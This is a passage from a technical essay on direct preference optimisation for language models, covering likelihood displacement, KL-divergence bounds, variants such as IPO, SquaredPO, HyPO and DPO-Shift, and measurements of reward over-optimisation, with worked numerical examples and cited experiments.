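The partial sum can be negative because it omits C, and the proof that KL divergence is non-negative requires a sum over every response. For the near policy, the partial sum is 0.105, the same as the reverse KL, because C's log-ratio is zero. For the far policy, it is 0.06 × (−1.90) + 0.02 × (−3.00) = −0.174. Adding the missing term for C, +1.404, gives the reverse KL of 1.230. Because the partial sum is negative, the in-sample objective would give the far policy a bonus for moving away from the reference.

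Each response contributes $\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot t \log t$ to the sum, where $t$ is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The function $t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$, so the penalty alone would push the probability of every in-sample response down to about 37 per cent of its reference value.

The reward could counteract this push, and Pipano and colleagues need an assumption to rule that out. They assume that for every in-sample response, some response outside the data has a reward at least as high. Under this assumption, every optimum of the in-sample objective gives each in-sample response at most $1/e$ of its reference probability. With $\hat{r}$ as the highest reward of any unseen response, the optimum has

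$$t = \exp\big((r(x, y) - \hat{r})/\beta - 1\big)$$

for each in-sample response, provided the resulting probabilities sum to less than one. Since $r(x, y) \le \hat{r}$, the exponent is at most −1. All remaining probability goes to the best unseen responses.

In the example, let $\beta = 1$, let A's reward be 1.10 higher than B's, and let C have the same reward as A. The ordinary objective then has its optimum at (0.55, 0.18, 0.27), so A becomes more probable than before. The in-sample objective has its optimum at (0.15, 0.05, 0.80). If C's reward is instead 0.90 higher than A's, the in-sample optimum is the far policy.

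Pipano and colleagues call their assumption mild, because a dataset usually has only two responses per prompt and some other possible response is very likely to be at least as good. That seems right for open-ended prompts, though it could fail for a question with a single correct one-word answer. More importantly, the result describes the optimum of an objective that nobody optimises directly. DPO's loss is just as compatible with the full KL penalty, so $1/e$ is not a prediction of how far the probability of chosen responses will fall in a real run.

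Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by splitting the DPO loss into two terms. One raises or lowers each labelled response according to how often it beats the alternatives. The other is a regulariser that grows with the gap between two responses' implicit rewards. At $\beta = 1$, the regulariser is 0.14 for A and B under both policies. From the near policy to the far one, it rises from 0.02 to 1.05 for A and C, and from 0.06 to 1.58 for B and C.

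The regulariser does not depend on preference labels, so it could cover every pair of responses, but standard DPO applies it only to labelled pairs. Guo and colleagues prove that, with the full regulariser, any optimum gives all unseen responses the same probability ratio to the reference model, with a higher ratio for preferred responses and a lower one for dispreferred responses. The far policy could not be an optimum, because its ratio is 4.6 for C and 0.15 for A.

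Summing over all responses is infeasible, so PRO treats the unseen ones as a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled responses. When responses are long, this probability is almost exactly 1 under both the policy and the reference model, so the hyper response's log-ratio stays near zero and gives the labelled log-ratios a nearly fixed reference point. This should limit how far the probabilities of chosen responses fall, but the policy can still redistribute probability among the unseen responses, so reverse KL could still grow.

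### SquaredPO and chosen responses that keep falling

Pipano and colleagues propose replacing $t \log t$ with a function whose minimum does not occur at a value of $t$ below 1. They use $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is never negative and is zero only where the policy and the reference model agree. The penalty on A and B is then 0.13 for the near policy and 2.51 for the far one. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, has the same form as the DPO loss except that it divides $\beta$ by $t$ for each response. If a response falls to half its reference probability, its effective $\beta$ doubles.

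They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with $\beta = 0.01$ and asked GPT-4 to compare its summaries with those from the untrained model. They also tested χPO, an earlier variant whose penalty function has its minimum at 0.57. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 ± 1.0 | 51.2 ± 0.8 | 50.8 ± 0.7 |
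| 2 | 45.0 ± 1.1 | 48.9 ± 1.1 | 50.6 ± 1.1 |
| 4 | 34.7 ± 1.3 | 48.3 ± 1.1 | 51.0 ± 0.7 |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but it hardly improved on the untrained model. The formula suggests that this is because the loss does little to push the policy far in either direction. With the chosen response unchanged, SquaredPO reaches a margin of 5 at $\beta = 0.01$ once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 4.7 nats, while DPO needs a fall of 500 nats. Raising the chosen response by more than 1 nat doesn't help either, because $(\log t)/t$, the quantity in SquaredPO's margin, shrinks beyond that point. Comparing SquaredPO with DPO at equal KL, rather than equal $\beta$, would show whether it does more than keep the policy close to the reference model.

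SquaredPO does not make the solution unique either, because its loss still gives one equation for two probabilities. Pipano and colleagues say they proved their condition on the penalty function necessary but not sufficient for preventing displacement. In their experiment, SquaredPO still lowered the probability of the chosen responses, but by less than DPO did.

They also followed individual chosen responses. Of those whose probability fell during the first pass of DPO, 99.63 per cent fell again in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.21 per cent under SquaredPO. This fits a loss that provides no pull back towards the reference model, but the pattern was much weaker when they trained Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. There, only 35.57 per cent of such responses kept falling under DPO, compared with 1.64 per cent under SquaredPO. Most of the chosen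 responses that fell at first under DPO in this setting therefore recovered at some point, even though the loss did not require it.

### Preferences that are nearly certain

An older objection to DPO is that even the margin, treated as finite so far, may have no limit. This objection motivated identity preference optimisation (IPO). *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises the claim that DPO overfits the preference data and ignores the KL term when preferences are certain or nearly certain.

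The DPO loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model, so if judges prefer A to B with probability $p$, the loss is lowest when A's log-ratio minus B's is $\frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Probability that a judge prefers A | Best difference at β = 0.1 (nats) | Best difference at β = 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 11.0 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.60 |
| 0.9999 | 92.1 | 9.21 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

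When one response is always preferred to the other, the DPO loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Preferences in a dataset often look this certain when they are not. If each pair is labelled only once, a judge who would pick A over B 60 per cent of the time can leave a record in which A won every comparison.

RLHF's separate reward model gives it some protection against this. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes that model as an important source of regularisation and explains that, without it, DPO may converge to policies that always give the same answer. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes the problem as an unbounded implicit reward that can outweigh the KL term. In practice, the finite number of training steps and conflicting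 labels on similar prompts limit the margin.

IPO replaces the reward in the objective with the probability that a response beats a competitor, which cannot exceed 1. Its loss is

$$\left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2$$

where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the target difference is 5 nats, and the loss rises again if the policy overshoots it. The drawback, according to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), is that every pair gets the same target, an implicit reward margin of 1/2. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a 62 per cent preference. IPO therefore pushes too hard on pairs that are closer than this and too little on pairs with a clear winner.

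IPO's target still applies only to the difference. At $\tau = 0.455$, the target is 1.10 nats, and the near and far policies both have an IPO loss of zero. *Preference as Reward* also objects that IPO keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities close to the reference model's without keeping either probability close. Rafailov and colleagues measured lower KL under IPO than under DPO for the same $\beta$, so a bounded margin may help reduce KL even though it doesn't guarantee a limit.

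### A relative margin can leave the rejected response ahead

DPO's margin measures improvement over the reference model. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, the policy can have a large margin and still assign that response a higher probability than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that even an IPO loss of zero leaves a pair in the wrong order if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\tau)$ nats.

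*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the DPO version of this problem "premature satisfaction". In its example, $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability 3 nats below that of the rejected one. After training has narrowed the gap to 1 nat, the rejected response is still 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one, but the margin is already +2, so the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped to 0.119.

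Their method, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral on such pairs. The margin in the example becomes −1, and the weight rises to 0.731. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, the HyPO policy gave the chosen response the higher probability in 60.4 per cent of evaluation pairs, compared with 55.9 per cent for DPO. HyPO won 55.9 per cent of head-to-head comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following. Its larger gains on the main benchmarks also depend on a better reference model and an extra margin. For the Llama-3 models, HyPO was 8.9 points ahead of DPO on average, and removing those two additions lowered its average by 4.2 points.

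Whether premature satisfaction is a fault depends on what you want from the reference model. The optimum of the KL-regularised objective multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so it can also leave the rejected response ahead. If judges prefer the chosen response 88 per cent of the time, Yuan's example has already reached that optimum, and pushing further means moving further from the reference model. The absolute comparison also depends on length, because each extra token usually lowers a response's log-probability. Yuan and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs started with the rejected response ahead, even when the reference model came from SimPO, a method that trains on log-probabilities without any reference. Some of those pairs may have started that way because the chosen response was longer. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that HyPO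 may amplify noise where the label is wrong and the reference model is right.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

The three-response example assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can then make a policy worse even with unlimited, clean preference data and perfect optimisation.

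DPO provably finds the implicit reward, among those the policy can express, that best matches the true preference probabilities, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. This weighting has no effect if the policy can express the true reward, but otherwise it can determine which reward DPO finds.

The counterexample has three responses, good, best and poor, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can raise the probability of the good response only by lowering that of the best one. If nearly all the comparisons are between good and poor, DPO raises $\theta$ to match the difference in their rewards, and the best response loses probability.

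At $\beta = 10$, $\theta$ is 0.1 and the probabilities are 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. Expected reward falls from 1 to 0.968, while reverse KL is only 0.003 nats. If most comparisons were between good and best, $\theta$ would be −0.05 and expected reward would rise to 1.017. The large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model but does not determine whether expected reward rises. RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise expected reward in either case, because it averages the reward over the policy's own responses.

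A one-parameter policy proves that this failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often it affects language models. Gopalan and colleagues also tested a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable term to the implicit reward of each training response to account for what the policy cannot express. Llama-3.1-8B trained on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO answered 39.3 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.1 per cent after DPO and 25.4 per cent before either. The extra terms also change how closely the policy fits the training pairs, so misspecification may not explain all of this large gain.

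### What β does and does not guarantee

In the KL-regularised objective, $\beta$ weights the KL penalty, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it scales the margin in the DPO loss. When the reward is fixed, the penalty limits the KL. If the rewards for a prompt differ by at most $R$, the log-ratios under the optimal policy differ by at most $R/\beta$. Because probabilities sum to one, the log-ratios cannot all be positive. None of them can therefore exceed $R/\beta$, and neither can their average, the reverse KL. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 10 nats.

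This limit does not apply to DPO, because DPO fixes neither the range of the rewards nor the log-ratios of unseen responses. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that the implicit reward changes with the policy during training, and that multiplying the reward and $\beta$ by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A value such as $\beta = 0.1$ therefore gives no information about distance from the reference policy unless the scale of the reward is also known.

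A higher $\beta$ reduces the log-ratio difference that DPO needs for a given loss. For a pair's loss to fall to 0.01, the difference must reach 46 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 4.6 at $\beta = 1$. Rafailov and colleagues also found a clear relation between $\beta$ and the measured KL at the end of training, so raising $\beta$ is reasonable when a policy drifts too far. But keeping reverse KL below a particular value requires measuring it on the policy's own responses.

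## Finding where the lost probability went

In the earlier three-response example, the far policy moved most of its probability to response C, which was not in the preference data. This does little harm if C is as good as the chosen response and serious harm if C is wrong or dangerous, but the log would look the same in either case.

### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues call this kind of fall likelihood displacement. It occurs when preference training lowers both the loss over the dataset and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. When the reference model is the starting checkpoint, the second condition means that the average `rewards/chosen` over the training pairs is negative. Likelihood displacement is common, and Pipano and colleagues cite eleven papers that report it.

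Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Which is more likely depends partly on the task. A mathematics question has few correct answers, so almost any displaced probability goes to wrong ones. Razin and colleagues suggest that this is why DPO has reportedly lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. Open-ended requests have many good answers, and because DPO has worked well for general instruction following, they think displacement there may often be benign.

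### One prompt and one-token answers

Their simplest experiment used prompts from Persona, a dataset in which the model says whether it agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned three models for one pass on one-word answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt with $\beta = 0.1$. They repeated this with up to ten prompts per setting and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step. A leading space turns a word into a different token, so " Yes" and "Yes" have separate probabilities.

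| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Similar tokens that gained | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | " Yes", " yes" | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | " No" | "Yes", " Yes", " yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | " Yes", " yes" | None listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", " No" | "yes", "Yeah" |
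| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes", " yes", " Yes" | None listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", " Sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest drop in probability in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because in Llama-3-8B the probability had moved from "Yes" to other spellings of yes. Tokens with the opposite meaning appeared only when the chosen and rejected tokens were similar to each other.

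The most striking case is "No" over "Never", but the effect was brief. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by step 5 and was among the three biggest gainers in all eight stable runs. A model stopped at that point would often have given the opposite answer. By step 25, "Yes" had dropped out of the top three, and by step 100 the gains were in forms of "no" with a leading space, 0.40 for " no" and 0.44 for " No". In Gemma-2B, "yes" or "Yeah" reached the top three in only one or two of ten runs.

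With a lower learning rate and IPO instead of DPO, "Yes" was still up by 0.50 at step 25 in all ten OLMo-1B runs. In Gemma-2B without SFT, "Yes" was among the top gainers at step 5 in seven of ten runs.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The second experiment is closer to real use. Its only aim was to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and used 85 per cent for training and the rest for testing. Each model generated two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label.

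After one pass of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4 per cent of the training prompts, down from 74.4 per cent. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Some prompts that a model had originally refused twice now got a compliant answer.

Most of the pairs contained two refusals, so the training resembled teaching a model to prefer "No" over "Never". Refusals also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on the pairs with two refusals, and when they trained only on the pairs with two compliant responses. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so how the reward model ranked refusals does not explain the fall. The learning rate may have made the fall larger than it would be in an ordinary run, because they tried five values and chose the highest that still lowered the loss. Even so, the logged loss would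 have fallen while the model became less safe.

### How the rejected response drags the chosen one down

Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and $g_l$ the same for the rejected response. A gradient is the direction in which a small change raises a quantity fastest. DPO moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so for a small step the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

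$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \propto \langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2$$

The first change minus the second is $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin grows. But the chosen response loses probability whenever the overlap $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. Similar responses have a large overlap, but it can exceed $\|g_w\|^2$ only if $g_l$ is also longer than $g_w$.

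Razin and colleagues look at the last stage of a language model to see what determines the overlap. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding $W_z$, and the token's logit is the inner product $\langle W_z, h \rangle$. For simplicity, they assume training can change each $h$ directly.

With one-token responses, DPO moves $h$ along $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. Each token's logit shifts by the inner product of its unembedding with that difference. Suppose unembeddings have one dimension, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never", a more emphatic no, at −2. Training for "No" over "Never" moves $h$ by −1 − (−2) = +1 times the step size, towards "Yes". With a step size of 1, the probabilities change as follows.

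| | Before | Change in logit | After | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | 0.60 | −1 | 0.41 | −0.37 |
| "Never" (rejected) | 0.30 | −2 | 0.08 | −1.37 |
| "Yes" | 0.10 | +1 | 0.51 | +1.63 |

DPO has raised the log-ratio difference from 0 to 1, as intended, and "Yes" is now the most likely answer. Real unembedding vectors have thousands of dimensions, and most of the difference between two similar tokens can lie in directions largely unrelated to the chosen token's meaning.

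Training also changes the unembeddings, and this helps the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that a chosen one-token response never loses probability if $h$ stays fixed and only the unembeddings change. Their proof counts against Ren and Sutherland's earlier explanation, the "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of the rejected response moves probability mainly to tokens that are already likely. Ren and Sutherland analysed the same fixed-$h$ setting, where the upward push on the chosen token cancels the squeezing effect on that token.

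Squeezing may still affect which other responses gain probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that probability can flow to outputs that nobody preferred, particularly those that were already likely after SFT. In its demonstration, the chosen responses gained probability too, so a positive `rewards/chosen` does not rule out a bad response gaining as well. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) treats squeezing as one of several patterns and adds "valley collapse", in which the probability of already unlikely responses falls disproportionately.

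### Scoring pairs before training

Longer responses overlap in another way. All positions share the same unembeddings, so lowering a token of the rejected response also affects the chosen response at positions with a similar hidden embedding. The theory gives each pair of positions a coefficient between −2 and 2. On average, over 69 per cent of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined. Setting them all to 1 gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

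$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings across all positions of the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The score is the dot product of the two sums minus the dot product of $H_w$ with itself. It has the same form as the condition on the gradients, so a high score predicts a fall in the chosen response's probability. If $H_w = (4, 1)$, a rejected response with $H_l = (5, 1)$ scores 21 − 17 = +4, and one with $H_l = (1, 4)$ scores 8 − 17 = −9.

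Computing the score takes one forward pass over the dataset and no training. To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, took groups of 512 from five points of the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. For every model they tried, the groups with higher scores showed larger falls in the chosen responses' log-probability. In the groups with the lowest scores, the chosen responses became more likely. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, nor the similarity of the two final hidden embeddings predicted the falls.

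The score also depends on response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99 per cent of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so extra tokens in the rejected response usually raise the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one. When filtering data, Razin and colleagues therefore replaced the sums with averages over tokens.

### Filtering, an SFT term and DPO-Shift

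In the refusal experiment, the researchers kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response, prevented the fall in refusals on the full dataset but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. They had tuned the term's weight for the highest refusal rate, so the comparison was reasonably fair.

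The filtering kept only 5 per cent of the training set, about 18 pairs, and the fall in refusals returned when more than 15 per cent was kept. Under the reported settings of one pass in batches of 32, 18 pairs allow one update, while the full set allows about twelve. The filtered run may therefore have done better partly because it was shorter, although a shorter run alone would not explain why refusals rose.

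Filtering by CHES score mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two compliant responses. The judge had already labelled those, so filtering by label might have worked about as well in this experiment. CHES would be more useful for data without such categories. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by it improves general instruction following.

*DPO-Shift* changes the loss, not the data. It multiplies the implicit reward of the rejected response by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1, which changes the first-order effect on the chosen response to $\|g_w\|^2 - f \langle g_w, g_l \rangle$. Compared with DPO, this helps the chosen response whenever the overlap $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ is positive, as it was in 71.4 per cent of UltraFeedback test pairs for Llama 3-8B after SFT. The margin usually shrinks, because the same change also weakens the push on the rejected response.

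Some preference pairs in UltraFeedback contain very similar responses. In one example from the paper, the chosen answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected answer leaves out "the protagonist". In another, both answers are "Female." If two responses are identical, their log-ratios cancel and DPO's gradient is zero, so near-duplicates are a bigger danger than exact duplicates.

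With $f$ below 1, lowering both log-ratios equally raises the loss. At $\beta = 1$ and $f = 0.95$, the near policy from the earlier example has a loss of 0.296 and the far policy 0.327, whereas DPO gave both 0.288. The paper recommends values of $f$ close to 1 and reports better results than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and in direct comparisons. DPO-Shift still has no term for responses outside the pair, so it can reduce how much probability is lost but doesn't control where the rest goes.

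### Spillover from other pairs

The overlap also exists between different training pairs. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this with 64 prompts. Each prompt had a chosen and a rejected response from GPT-4o, a lightly reworded copy of the chosen response, and an independent response that differed from both in meaning and style. They took a single gradient step and measured how the log-probability of each response changed.

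After a step on one pair, the chosen response gained probability and the rejected response lost some. The reworded copy also gained probability, although it was not in the training data, and the independent response's probability barely changed. After a step on all 64 pairs together, many of the chosen responses lost probability. Kim and colleagues attribute this to "semantic spillover", in which an update for one response also changes the probabilities of similar responses to other prompts.

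Spillover clearly happened with the reworded copies, but the evidence that it caused the falls is weaker. The batch update formula sums the 64 gradients without dividing by 64, so the step on the whole batch may also have been much larger. An oversized step can lower the probability of a chosen response even without spillover from other pairs.

Razin and colleagues' theory supports the explanation. For one-token responses and prompts whose hidden embeddings point in similar directions, training on a second pair can lower the probability of the first pair's chosen token, either by rejecting that token or by raising a competing one. If one prompt has "Yes" as its chosen answer and a similar prompt trains "Sure" over "Maybe", some of the gain for "Sure" can carry over to the first prompt at the expense of "Yes". That would be harmless, but the same process could spread a bad answer. Removing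 similar pairs one at a time therefore can't guarantee that the probability of every chosen response will rise.

### Telling the two cases apart

**Fresh generations** show directly where the probability went, and the responses that a run generates to estimate reverse KL can be reused for this. Of 100 responses from the far policy, about 92 would be C, each with a log-ratio of +1.53. Sorting the responses by log-ratio and reading the highest ones would reveal C, whereas the average log-ratio of 1.23 nats shows only that probability had moved. When responses are long, it is better to compare ones of similar length, since log-ratios are sums over tokens.

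Comparing the policy's samples with samples from the reference model, generated on the same prompts and with the same settings, shows what the policy has stopped writing. If a tenth of the reference model's answers are requests for clarification and none of the policy's are, the policy's samples alone won't reveal the gap. Rare behaviour takes many samples to detect. Finding no harmful answers among 300 independent responses is still compatible with a rate of about 1 per cent.

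**Known alternatives** can be scored without generating anything. Kim and colleagues' set-up is a good template, with a clearly bad response added for each held-out prompt. The table gives the likely meaning of changes in log-probability relative to the reference model.

| Chosen response | Other good responses | Known bad responses | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rise | Fall | Benign displacement |
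| Falls | Fall | Rise | Catastrophic displacement |
| Falls | Fall | Fall | The gains went to text outside the test set, so read fresh generations |
| Rises | Rise | Rise | No displacement of the chosen response, but the bad responses still need attention |

For short answers, the probabilities of all the variants should be added. In the OLMo-1B runs, the probability of "No" alone looked like it had collapsed at step 100, but " no" and " No" had gained a combined 0.84. This isn't possible for long answers, because a refusal can be worded in millions of ways. One particular refusal can become less likely while refusals as a group become more common, so tracking a few fixed texts can provide a warning but can't measure how often the model refuses.

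For a run meant to increase refusals, a **behaviour test** should measure the refusal rate on held-out unsafe prompts before and after training, using the same judge and sampling settings. With 65 test prompts, about the number in the SORRY-Bench experiment, a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a fall of 5 points could easily be chance, unlike a fall of 40. Harmless prompts are worth adding, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the unsafe ones. The test should also run at several checkpoints, including early ones, because a single test at the end can miss a temporary change. In OLMo-1B, the opposite answer appeared and disappeared within 25 steps.

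## Checking whether more KL still buys better responses

The policy must diverge from the reference model to improve on it, but beyond a certain point, further divergence can make its responses worse even while the preference loss keeps falling. Finding that point requires measuring reverse KL on the policy's own responses at several checkpoints and having a judge outside the training process rate the quality of those same responses.

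### Over-optimising a learned reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then used PPO to optimise a GPT-3 policy for a proxy's score. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell.

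With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold score over the starting policy followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{fit}} \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{fit}}$ are constants chosen to fit each curve. Gao and colleagues write the second one simply as $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with DPO's coefficient. The peak is at $\log d = \alpha/\beta_{\text{fit}} - 1$. For $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{fit}} = 0.5$, the formula gives these values:

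| KL (nats) | $d$ | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 12.3 | 3.5 | 1.31 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | 0 |

The first nat brings almost three-quarters of the maximum gain, though the formula probably fails very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. The gain is the same at 12.3 nats as at 4, even though the KL has tripled. Whatever the two constants are, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at which it peaks.

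Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They calculate its KL as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing from 1,000 responses gives a KL of only 5.9 nats. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-$n$, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. They therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting quality, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

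In PPO training, the gold score at any given KL was about the same with a KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

### The same hump under DPO

DPO trains no separate reward model, so it was not obvious that the same thing would happen. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in their 2024 paper on scaling laws, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After SFT on the TL;DR summaries, they trained each model for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on 92,000 preference pairs. They used three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related loss that reaches zero once a pair's margin is 1. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each loss and model size, for a total of 63 combinations. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries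 from the dataset.

For all three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC), the win rate first rose with KL and then fell. The smallest model did worst. At the same settings, it reached much higher KL than the larger models and showed over-optimisation almost immediately. DPO and SLiC behaved alike. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation, and the 6.9B model trained with it showed little or none.

In runs with a low $\beta$, the win rate was usually highest after about a quarter of the epoch, then fell as KL continued to grow. At the batch size of 128, a quarter of the data is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peaks could have come somewhat earlier or later.

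Gao's formula fitted these results well when the GPT-4 win rate replaced the gold score, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ fitted about equally well, so the data support a hump but don't favour Gao's equation over this one. Each win rate is also fairly noisy, since a rate near 50 per cent on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The evidence for the hump therefore comes from the pattern across many runs, not from any single pair of checkpoints.

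Rafailov and colleagues also found the hump when they plotted win rate against the forward KL estimated from held-out chosen responses. If SFT used similar responses, `rewards/chosen` on a validation set can therefore show roughly how far a run has moved along the curve, but not whether it has passed the peak.

### Other models, online data and the position of the peak

These 2024 experiments used small models, and Rafailov and colleagues write that they lacked the computing power for larger ones. They did find similar curves for DPO and SLiC with a newer model, Gemma2-2b, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

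Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, repeated the summarisation experiment with Llama-3.2-3B and a gold reward model as the judge. At $\beta = 0.01$, DPO and most of its variants reached their best win rates after training on 30 to 40 per cent of the data, then got worse as KL increased. The exceptions were χPO and the paper's own method, IS-DPO, which gives a pair less weight as the policy becomes less likely to produce responses like those in the pair.

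*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared offline training, which uses a fixed set of preference pairs, with online training, which collects new pairs from the current policy. On all four datasets, performance under both methods rose and then fell as KL increased. Online training generally performed better at the same KL and reached a higher peak.

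Nguyen and colleagues offer an explanation for this difference. For a small margin $m$, the DPO loss is approximately

$$0.693 - \tfrac{1}{2}m + \tfrac{1}{8}m^2$$

The second term pushes the margin up, and the squared term pulls it back towards zero. If the policy has just generated both responses, the squared term pulls, on average, in the direction that lowers reverse KL, so online training has something close to a real KL penalty. If the responses come from the reference model, this holds only while the policy stays close to that model. In an example with four possible responses, Nguyen and colleagues found that the squared term's direction and the direction that lowers reverse KL matched well at a high $\beta$ but separated quickly as $\beta$ fell, and could even become opposed. That would help explain why the runs with the lowest $\beta$ deteriorate soonest.

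*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that DPO has no reward model to exploit during training, and that its over-optimisation is instead overfitting to the preference data. Overfitting may well contribute, especially over several epochs. But in Rafailov's experiments, quality fell before any pair had been used twice, and the loss on held-out pairs did not track the fall. Overfitting would normally raise that loss.

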